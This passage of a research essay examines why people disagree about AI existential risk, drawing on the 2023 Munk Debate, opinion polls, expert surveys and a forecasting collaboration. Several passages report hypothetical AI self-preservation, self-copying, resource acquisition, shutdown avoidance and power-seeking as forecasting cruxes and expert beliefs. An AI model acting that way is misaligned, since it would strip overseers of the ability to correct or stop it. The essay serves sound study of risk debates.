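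Byrnes complained that both sides had used emotional associations as well as arguments. He gave no examples, but the interviews and the debate contain several. Tegmark compared people who dismissed the risk to the characters in *Don't Look Up*, a film in which the public ignores an approaching comet, and likened AI companies to the tobacco industry. Mitchell called the fears science fiction and told Griffiths it was "great marketing" to claim that a product could destroy humanity. These remarks could persuade an audience to distrust one side without giving it a reason to change its estimate of the danger.

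All four speakers and Griffiths kept moving from whether the risk existed to what governments should do about it. Tegmark wanted AI companies to prove that their systems were safe before release, as drug companies must. LeCun wanted AI to be open source so that people everywhere could inspect and improve it. Byrnes thought these subjects belonged in a separate discussion. He considered the existential risk a very big problem but was weakly against the proposed ban on large training runs, just as someone can think alcoholism is a big problem without wanting to bring back Prohibition.

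When a debate moves to policy, the vote becomes harder to interpret. A listener who thinks extinction is quite likely may still reject the motion because she opposes a pause and the motion seems to lead to one. Her vote would then depend on how high she thinks the risk must be to justify a pause, which Griffiths had not asked about.

Byrnes admitted that he had taken a side. Half of his analysis was about how he might change LeCun's and Mitchell's minds, and he did not say what would change his own. He thought his disagreement with LeCun depended on whether LeCun's design would produce obedient machines. If LeCun could be persuaded that it would not, Byrnes expected other arguments to fail too, since good people could not use powerful, safe AI against bad people if nobody knew how to build it. In the terms of Koçak and colleagues, the design was the root of the disagreement and the argument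 about bad people was derivative. LeCun might not have agreed, because he had told Griffiths that people would abandon AI they could not make safe.

Sceptical listeners had different criticisms. Chartable's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary* agrees with Mitchell that people should base discussions of risk on data from existing systems, and criticises Bengio for relying too much on speculation about future ones. Bengio would probably have agreed that he was speculating about future systems but not that this was a fault, since he did not think GPT-4 was the danger. When LeCun's side argued that nobody could disprove the scenarios, Bengio replied that nobody had evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but everyone could see AI systems improving.

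### The audience vote

At the start, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening. Griffiths asked for a show of hands but could not see a clear majority, so he declared a provisional draw and promised to email everyone a ballot.

Reports of the final result differ. Von Wendt first saw 61% to 39% at the end of the video. A commenter on his post later copied the organisers' updated tally of 64% to 36%, with a gain of 4% for LeCun and Mitchell. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* also reports a gain of 4%, but the official Munk Debates page now shows a swing of 3%. Rounding could explain the difference between 3% and 4%. For example, if support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the rounded figures would be 67% and 64%, but the fall of 3.8 points would round to 4.

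On the best evidence, therefore, support for the motion fell by 3 or 4 points, to 64%. LeCun and Mitchell won under the contest's rules because the vote moved in their direction, even though almost two thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

Uneven response to the emailed ballot could have produced the swing without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and all kept their opinions. If half of the supporters and 57% of the opponents returned the ballot, the result would be 335 votes to 188, or 64% to 36%. The organisers do not appear to have published how many people replied.

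Many people can change their minds even when the swing is small, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. In a notice six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But the swing would also have been 3 points if 10% of the audience had moved against the motion and 7% had moved towards it.

The two-thirds majority shows that most voters were willing to call AI an existential threat. Even a perfect count would not have shown how probable they thought a catastrophe was or what they would have given up to prevent one. Two people who both put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 2% could vote differently, one for the motion because she would call a 2% chance of extinction a threat, and the other against it because he thinks disaster is very unlikely. A third person who puts the chance at 0.01% might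 vote for the motion if he accepts Tegmark's definition.

### What other formats drew out

Griffiths's podcast interviews gave the speakers more room to admit doubts. LeCun told him of his own safety design, "we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." One viewer, himself sceptical about AI doom, thought LeCun had not made this clear to the audience in Toronto. LeCun had little reason to dwell on the weak points of his case there, since he had six minutes and was trying to win a vote.

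Griffiths ended each interview by asking which of the other side's arguments was most credible. LeCun chose the difficulty of designing AI to be safe, and Mitchell chose misuse by bad actors. Tegmark and Bengio instead discussed the prospects for preventing a catastrophe, partly because Griffiths had suggested regulation as a possible answer. These replies are more useful for the substitution test than most of the speeches because they indicate what kind of evidence might change each person's mind.

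The wording of a motion also matters. In the 2021 podcast, Russell and Mitchell debated whether the quest for "true AI" was "one of the great existential risks of our time", and spent a significant part of the debate on what intelligence meant. If true AI must by definition understand its instructions, it cannot cause a disaster by misunderstanding them, but a machine that falls short of the definition still could. Russell and Mitchell could have accepted the same forecast about such a machine and still disagreed about the motion.

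Other broadcasters chose guests who disagreed about priorities. Earlier in June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark appeared on the American news programme Democracy Now! with Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Unlike the Munk Debate, the programme did not need anyone to argue that AI posed no existential threat, so guests could accept that a catastrophe was possible and argue about how much attention it should get compared with the harm AI is already doing to people. Mitchell raised that issue in both her opening and closing statements at the Munk Debate, but the motion did not cover it, so the audience could not vote on it.

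## The reasons that the public and AI researchers gave in surveys

The Munk Debate audience voted only for or against a motion. Pollsters have asked thousands of people more specific questions, including how likely AI is to cause human extinction and whether developers should pause. The think tank Rethink Priorities also asked people who disagreed with the extinction statement why they did.

### The polls of April and June 2023

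In April 2023 Rethink Priorities told 2,444 American adults that some technology leaders had called for a pause on certain kinds of AI research and that others objected. After adjusting the answers to match the US population, it estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose one, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. The polling company YouGov had recently found 58–61% support, but only one of its three versions of the question mentioned the objections.

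Far fewer people, an estimated 22%, thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and an estimated 9% thought so for the next ten years. Even if everyone in that 22% supported a pause, another 29% of adults supported one without thinking extinction even moderately likely within 50 years. So more than half of the pause's supporters, like most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, wanted more caution but did not expect an apocalypse.

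In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) used multiple regression on the April poll to estimate how each attitude was related to support for a pause when the other answers stayed the same. Support was higher among people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely, who worried more about AI, or who expected it to do more harm than good. Those who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause.

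Whether people expect AI to do more good than harm depends partly on their forecasts and partly on their values. Two people may both predict that AI will cure a disease and put a million people out of work, but disagree about whether that is more good than harm. So although the regression shows that support for a pause was associated with more than the perceived chance of extinction, it can't show how much of the rest was due to values.

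Older people were less likely to think AI would cause extinction, yet the oldest group gave the pause the most support. The opposite seems to have been true of young adults, who thought extinction more likely but, in the June poll, were the most likely to disagree with the extinction statement. The generations must have differed in something besides how likely they thought extinction was, perhaps a value or a belief about another danger, such as climate change.

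In the June poll, Rethink Priorities showed 2,407 adults the extinction statement three days after its publication. An estimated 59% of Americans agreed with it, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 26% on average, but a few very high answers raised that figure. The median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%.

Only about 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero. Since 26% disagreed with the statement, at least half of those who disagreed must have thought there was some chance of extinction. But that group could include people who put the chance at one in a million as well as people who put it at one in ten, so it could contain many people like Anna as well as people like Ben.

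### The coded reasons for disagreeing

To learn more about opposition to the extinction statement, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS (Center for AI Safety) statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher labelled each comment with the themes it mentioned, and a second checked the labels. Unlike the earlier polls' results, these are not adjusted to match the US population.

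| Theme | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | 123 | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | 80 | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| Not yet | 21.6% | 74 | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| Control | 8.8% | 30 | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| Benefits | 8.8% | 30 | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
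| Not capable | 5.0% | 17 | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| Not physical | 0.6% | 2 | AI could not cause extinction "without a physical body" |

The percentages add up to 107% because one comment could mention several themes. The most common combination was "other priorities" with "not yet", which 27 of the 342 people (7.9%) mentioned. Subtracting this overlap from the sum of 36% and 21.6% leaves 49.7% who mentioned at least one of the two themes.

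The researchers labelled only what people explicitly wrote. For example, they would not have labelled "AI is nothing to worry about" as "not extinction", even though the person who wrote it presumably thought extinction unlikely. So 23.4% probably underestimates the share of people who objected because they doubted that AI would cause extinction.

### Whether "other priorities" is about values

People who gave the most common reason, "other priorities", may have ranked other dangers above AI because they thought those dangers were more likely, although the theme sounds like a matter of values. One of them wrote that pandemics and wars over resources were "much more realistic threats". If this person came to believe that extinction from AI was as likely as a pandemic, the objection would disappear. Another wrote that AI powerful enough to cause extinction was "a ways off", which is a forecast.

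Comments that rank dangers by how bad they are can also reflect a judgment of likelihood. The person who wrote "It's not nuclear war bad" probably doubted that AI would cause human extinction at all, since they cannot have meant that killing everyone would be less bad than a nuclear war. The April poll supports this reading. When people chose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and only 4% AI.

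Other comments are closer to value judgments. One person thought there were "other higher priority tasks for the government", and another wanted resources to go to climate change and social movements instead of AI. Both might have kept these priorities even if they had thought AI was fairly likely to cause extinction. But their comments are too short to rule out that they were relying on a forecast, and the second person also called the other risks "more pressing right now".

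Rethink Priorities quotes 21 comments under this theme. By a rough count, eight mention how likely or how soon the danger is, ten say only that AI is a smaller problem or less dangerous, and three simply put other things first. The think tank chose some of these comments to illustrate urgency, so these proportions may not hold for all 123 people.

The balance between probability and values therefore depends heavily on how one classifies "other priorities". The table compares two ways of classifying them. Both count "benefits" as a reason about values and all the remaining themes, including the timing of the danger, as reasons about probability. The results are ranges because Rethink Priorities reports only some of the overlaps between themes.

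| | "Other priorities" counted as values | "Other priorities" counted as probability |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave a reason about probability | 44–59% | 64–87% |
| People who gave a reason about values | 36–45% | 9% |

If "other priorities" is a reason about values, the two kinds of reason were almost equally common, and at least the 27 people who also wrote "not yet" gave both. If it is a reason about probability, almost no one gave reasons about values. The true split is probably between these two results, but closer to the second, because so many of the quoted comments compare how dangerous the threats are.

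Even the 9% may be too high, because some people who mentioned AI's benefits also denied that it could cause extinction. One wrote that AI currently seemed much more beneficial than harmful, but that the answer would probably change if AI became more harmful. None of the quoted respondents said that AI's benefits justified a serious chance of extinction, which would have been the clearest sign of a high threshold.

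Counting "not yet" as a reason about probability is also questionable. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people seemed to think nobody needed to worry about AI now simply because it could not yet cause extinction. That conclusion requires other factual premises, such as that AI will not improve quickly and that people will have time to respond when it does. But a person who expects the danger in a hundred years may also care less about people who will be alive then, which would be a value.

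Some people may have objected only to the wording. Those who took "alongside" to mean "equal in rank to" could reject the statement and still want governments to do something about AI. One of them thought AI was "worth considering the risks of but not to that extreme".

Younger people in the sample were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43.3% versus 27.8%). Many of them may have been thinking of climate change, which came up often. This could help explain why young adults disagreed with the statement more often in June despite taking extinction from AI more seriously in April. But we can't tell from this whether they thought climate change was more likely to kill people or cared about it more for other reasons.

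Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they hold an opinion, and may produce a reason only when a researcher asks for one. A person may also have several sufficient reasons and write down just one. The researchers did not code the comments of people who agreed with the statement. If many of those people also thought climate change was more important, that belief would not explain why the two groups disagreed.

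### Researchers' probabilities and their main worries

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. AI Impacts, the project behind the survey, had run similar ones in 2016 and 2022. Researchers were asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and half of those who answered said 5% or more. The question did not specify a time frame.

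About 68% of the researchers thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Yet nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all the researchers, gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. One would expect this if safety research requires less sacrifice than slowing down.

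Some researchers objected to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited but declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who expected AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Asking someone for a probability of extinction can make extinction seem a more serious possibility.

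*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues avoided asking for probabilities because they thought such questions hid how uncertain researchers were and how much their views varied. Only 3% of respondents named an existential risk. The researchers' views of which risks mattered were surprisingly close to the public's.

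The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other, because a researcher could answer 5% in the AI Impacts survey and also tell O'Donovan and colleagues that misinformation was the greatest worry. The researcher might think misinformation is more certain or easier to address, or might put the people it already harms first. The 3% figure measures what researchers worry about most, so it doesn't show that the other 97% thought extinction improbable or would have opposed a pause.

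### Field's survey of technical beliefs

The AI safety researcher Severin Field tried to find out why experts' estimates differ so much. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, he emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% responded, and he analysed 111 people's answers. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

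Field asked how strongly people agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The answers formed two clusters. People in the first cluster thought of AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off if it misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the second thought of advanced AI as an agent that might be uncontrollable. They expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

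These technical beliefs correlated with how soon people wanted artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The statement that people could always turn AI off got an average rating of 3.4 from people who wanted it soon and 1.8 from people who thought nobody should ever build it. This resembles the argument between LeCun and Bengio, who disagreed mainly about whether engineers could keep advanced AI under control.

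Field's correlations are compatible with three explanations. The most obvious is that people who think AI will be easy to control see less reason to delay it. Alternatively, people who are excited about AI, or whose salaries depend on it, could find it comforting to believe that it can be switched off. A third factor could also produce both opinions. For example, an engineer might pick up a relaxed view of the danger and a taste for fast progress from the same colleagues, without either causing the other. Deciding between these explanations would require following people over time, or changing one of their beliefs and seeing whether the other changed.

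The same problem affects his suggestion that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Reading about the subject may have made people more worried, but those who were already worried also had more reason to read about it. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety, so they were likely to be both knowledgeable and concerned. Some of the other links were weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts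 for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

Some of Field's results suggest that the experts disagreed more about how likely catastrophe was than about whether to pay attention to it. On the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry professionals 3.57, a gap of two points. On the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, the averages were 4.71 and 3.71, a gap of only one point. Overall, 43% agreed that people overstate the risks and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both. These experts may have thought the danger was small but still large enough to deserve research. However, the sample included only about ten safety researchers, so their averages could easily have been different.

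Field could hardly have found that values were the main cause, because he asked little about them. He didn't ask how much risk people would accept, what they hoped to gain from AI, or how they weighed present people against future ones. One statement, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry.

### Polls from 2026

The newest poll of the public to ask about both likelihood and a pause comes from September 2026. The polling company Public First conducted it online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, the week when two Anthropic employees put the chance that AI would destroy humanity within ten years at 10%. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports in Chinese in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) that 17% of Americans thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a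 small one and 7% none. The first two groups make up the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue. At least 15% of Americans therefore saw a moderate or greater risk but didn't choose a pause. They may have accepted the risk for the sake of AI's benefits, or doubted that a pause would work. The poll also found that if making AI safer meant the United States fell behind other countries, 43% would accept that, while 37% would rather take the risk and keep the lead.

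Each answer to the poll's question about a pause included a reason. People could support a pause because AI was already advanced enough, or support continuing because AI could bring benefits. Someone who wanted a pause for fear of extinction had to choose an answer that gave a different reason, so the poll is better evidence of whether people wanted a pause than of their reasons.

Wording also makes other polls hard to compare. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But saying one is "concerned" can reflect a probability or a value. As Elsey and Moss had pointed out about an earlier YouGov poll, people may say it because they think a disaster is likely, because they think it would be terrible, or because they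 feel anxious about it.

Support also depends on what people would have to give up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but wanted to slow its development, not stop it. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought development was too fast. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many thought the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half gave competing with China that much importance. A person could share all these priorities and still oppose a pause that forced a choice between them.

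People who think AI is likely to cause extinction do not necessarily treat it as a political priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. Despite the title, these voters may have cared but expected the danger to be distant, or thought no politician could do much about it. Most of the voters who did name AI as a top issue therefore did not think extinction likely, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

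An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 found that people who were pessimistic about AI were more likely to want more regulation, but many optimists wanted it too. Of those who expected AI's effects to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected very positive effects, although the latter group had only 84 people.

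### Whether any survey separates probability from values

None of these surveys statistically separates disagreement about probabilities from disagreement about values. Elsey and Moss came closest with the April 2023 poll, because their regression distinguished the perceived chance of extinction from other attitudes. But they did not measure how much risk people would accept, so they could not tell how much of the remaining disagreement this explained.

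Asking about more policies does not by itself solve this problem. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI development separately from support for banning advanced AI, which helps show whether people object to the size of the sacrifice. But one of its three questions about bans concerned sentient robots and AIs, which a person might oppose creating because they could suffer, even if they were safe for humans.

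Agreement with the extinction statement is also a poor measure of people's probability estimates and thresholds, as it was for the signatories. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the statement, but 43% put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment below 40%. These people had chosen to attend and were far more worried than the public.

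Researchers could learn more from a survey that varied the probability and the sacrifice independently, building on the method that Djulbegovic and colleagues used with physicians. They could ask one random group to suppose that AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and another group to suppose 20%. Within each group, half could consider a six-month pause and half a permanent ban. If support rose sharply from 1% to 20%, that would show that the perceived probability matters a great deal to people's decisions. If many people still opposed even a short pause at 20%, they would have to have other reasons, and the researchers could then ask whether they doubted that a pause would work or thought the sacrifice too great. Some people would refuse to suppose any probability, as Blake Richards might, and the researchers would have to count them separately.

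## Whether argument and new evidence changed minds

The dispute between the pause letter's supporters and opponents should have narrowed since 2023, as people learned more about AI, if most opponents were like Anna, who thought extinction extremely unlikely. New evidence of danger would not necessarily have brought the two sides closer if most opponents were like Ben, who accepted a 10% chance of extinction and still refused to sign.

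### Why a lasting disagreement can still be about facts

A dispute that continues after new evidence appears may be about values, but people can also disagree about a fact for decades.

People can see the same evidence and still disagree, partly because they start with different probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people who began with the same probabilities must have identical current estimates if they all know one another's estimates and know that everyone is rational. But people rarely begin with the same probabilities. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%, and both learn of a test result that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, the first should move to about 1%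 and the second to about 71%. Both have taken the evidence into account, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

People also differ in what they accept as evidence. A theoretical argument may convince some people, while others wait for the danger to be demonstrated in a real AI system.

Loyalty and self-interest can protect a factual belief too. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* notes that researchers have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by such motives. Yet in its experiments, conversations with evidence tailored to people's own reasons durably weakened those beliefs. A belief that has survived years of public argument might therefore still change if somebody answered its holder's actual reasons.

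### The adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023

From 1 April to 31 May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI. In this kind of study, people who disagree work together to find out why, and what evidence would bring them closer. The project began just after the pause letter reached the press and ended the day after the extinction statement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

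The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

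The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with a member of the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

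The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the way governments and the public had begun to respond. One had gone from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public opinion that culminated in "a public statement by most of the leading figures", probably the extinction statement.

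When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the other side's best arguments, the participants' lists closely matched that side's own, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the groups moved so little. Disputes on other subjects don't reliably change minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had and 41% said it was complicated.

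### What the forecasters expected to change their minds

The participants looked for cruxes, meaning events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table shows six of these. Each figure is a group median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

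| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's estimate of catastrophe: if it happens, if not | Sceptics' estimate of catastrophe: if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
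| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 17.8% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| International agreements enforce a pause of at least six months | 5%, 3% | 9%, 21.8% | 0.09%, 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |

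The first event was the best crux for bringing the two groups together. It would occur if METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation found all three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair of opponents whose expected convergence was the median of all possible pairs. The sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Learning whether the event had happened could be expected to narrow that gap only to about 21.5 points.

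Most of that narrowing would come if testers had not found the abilities by 2030, in which case the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%. If they did find them, that estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's only to 0.22%, leaving the two further apart than before. Someone watching the public debate could easily mistake the wider gap for proof that the two had never been arguing about evidence.

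The table's row on an enforced pause bears directly on the pause letter. In a future with such a pause, the concerned group's median risk estimate was less than half what it was without one, while the sceptics' was only a tenth lower. A world able to agree on a pause would probably be more careful in other ways too, so these figures are not estimates of r, the share of the risk that a pause removes. But they suggest that the two sides of the 2023 dispute may have disagreed about how much a pause would achieve as well as about the danger.

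The last two rows are about trust. News that prominent safety researchers had become much less worried would greatly reassure the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not have changed their estimates. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters changed their minds. People may expect colleagues whose judgement they trust to change their minds only for good reasons, which Rosenberg and colleagues think is a more likely explanation than loyalty.

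### Slow change and long arguments

The groups agreed about much of the future. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, counting only cognitive work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

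The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. They expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and companies to take years to adopt new inventions. They also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, since one wrong step can ruin the conclusion. The concerned participants thought such arguments were the best guide to something without precedent. They started from the view that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread across the world and many large mammals died out.

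Each group thought the outcome the other expected would require a long chain of events. If humanity dies out only when five independent things all go wrong, and each has a 50% chance of going wrong, the chance of extinction is about 3%. If humanity survives only when five independent things all go right, and each has a 50% chance of going right, the chance of extinction is about 97%. Two people could therefore give every step a 50% chance and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome they treat as the default, and no single discovery is likely to settle that disagreement.

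These are disagreements about how to predict the future, and none of them requires different values. Part of the gap also came from the definition of catastrophe and the time frame. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a collapse in people's satisfaction with their lives, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

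### Applying the substitution test to the forecasters

The institute chose the participants because their probabilities differed, so the study cannot show how much of the public dispute was about values. The researchers did not ask how high the risk would have to be to justify a pause, but some of the sceptics raised the subject themselves. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

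The second remark was about a disaster that could fall well short of extinction. The median sceptic gave AI a 1% chance of killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 32%. If the sceptic who made the remark shared the 1% estimate, raising it to 32% would not change the policy that sceptic supported. This resembles Clara and David's example of a pause with few drawbacks, where both probabilities were above the threshold.

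For extinction or permanent collapse, however, the choice of probability could change the decision. A sceptic who would act on a 1% chance of it should not act on the sceptics' median of 0.12%, but should act on the concerned group's 20%. That dispute would therefore be about probability. The same sceptic could agree with the concerned group about preventing one AI disaster and disagree about another, with no difference in values.

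The sceptics also had some sympathy for precaution. They were much more likely than the concerned participants to say that one of the best arguments for concern was that people should be very careful about extremely dangerous possibilities, even unlikely ones. This makes it doubtful that they were sceptical because they cared less about a catastrophe. But it is easier to call a risk high than to accept the sacrifices needed to reduce it, and a few remarks are not enough to tell what all 11 would have supported.

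The study also gives a reason to be careful with the substitution test. The concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates within weeks because policymakers had started paying attention. If people who spent two months on the question can misjudge what will change their minds, people may also be wrong about what they would do if they believed the probability was 20%.

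### Where the public disputants stood later

Yoshua Bengio has become more alarmed. At the time of the Munk Debate, he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself but worried about its successors. In September 2026 he said humanity was already "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) adds that he saw autonomous agents as the central threat. He had founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build safer AI, with CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. He seems to have changed his forecast and now thinks the danger is closer, but his priorities look much the same as in 2023.

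The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark leads, asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. In May 2025 the Guardian reported that Tegmark had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. At the earlier Munk Debate he had argued only that the risk was above zero, so the two statements do not show whether his estimate rose.

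Yann LeCun does not seem to have changed his view of how likely AI is to threaten humanity or how much priority that risk deserves. He told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea of such a threat was "complete B.S." In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI in a largely automated attack, he accused people of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open-source models out of existence. He left Meta at about that time to develop alternatives to language models, consistent with his 2023 prediction that better designs would replace them within five years.

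In a March 2025 column in *Science*, Melanie Mitchell acknowledged the impressive results of AI models that work through a problem in steps before answering, but questioned how far they were really reasoning. Her view of what AI can do had been one of her main reasons for doubting the existential threat. The column gives no sign that she had changed her mind about the danger or its priority.

Andrew Ng welcomed the American government's emphasis on AI's opportunities at the Paris summit in February 2025. He wanted people to talk about "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety", because he thought harm came from how people applied the technology. His views on both the danger and the benefits were close to those he held in 2023.

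*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt inventions. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI soon taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent. Both groups thought that AI would behave like a normal technology until something like strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, and that governments should require more transparency from developers.

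This agreement is informative because neither side had to change its forecast to reach it. If Narayanan and Kapoor came to expect strong AGI within a few years, they would by their own account have to stop treating AI as normal, so much of their dispute with *AI 2027* is about likelihood and timing. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, moved their AGI forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of uncertain estimates. That objection is partly about values, and a shorter forecast alone might not remove it.

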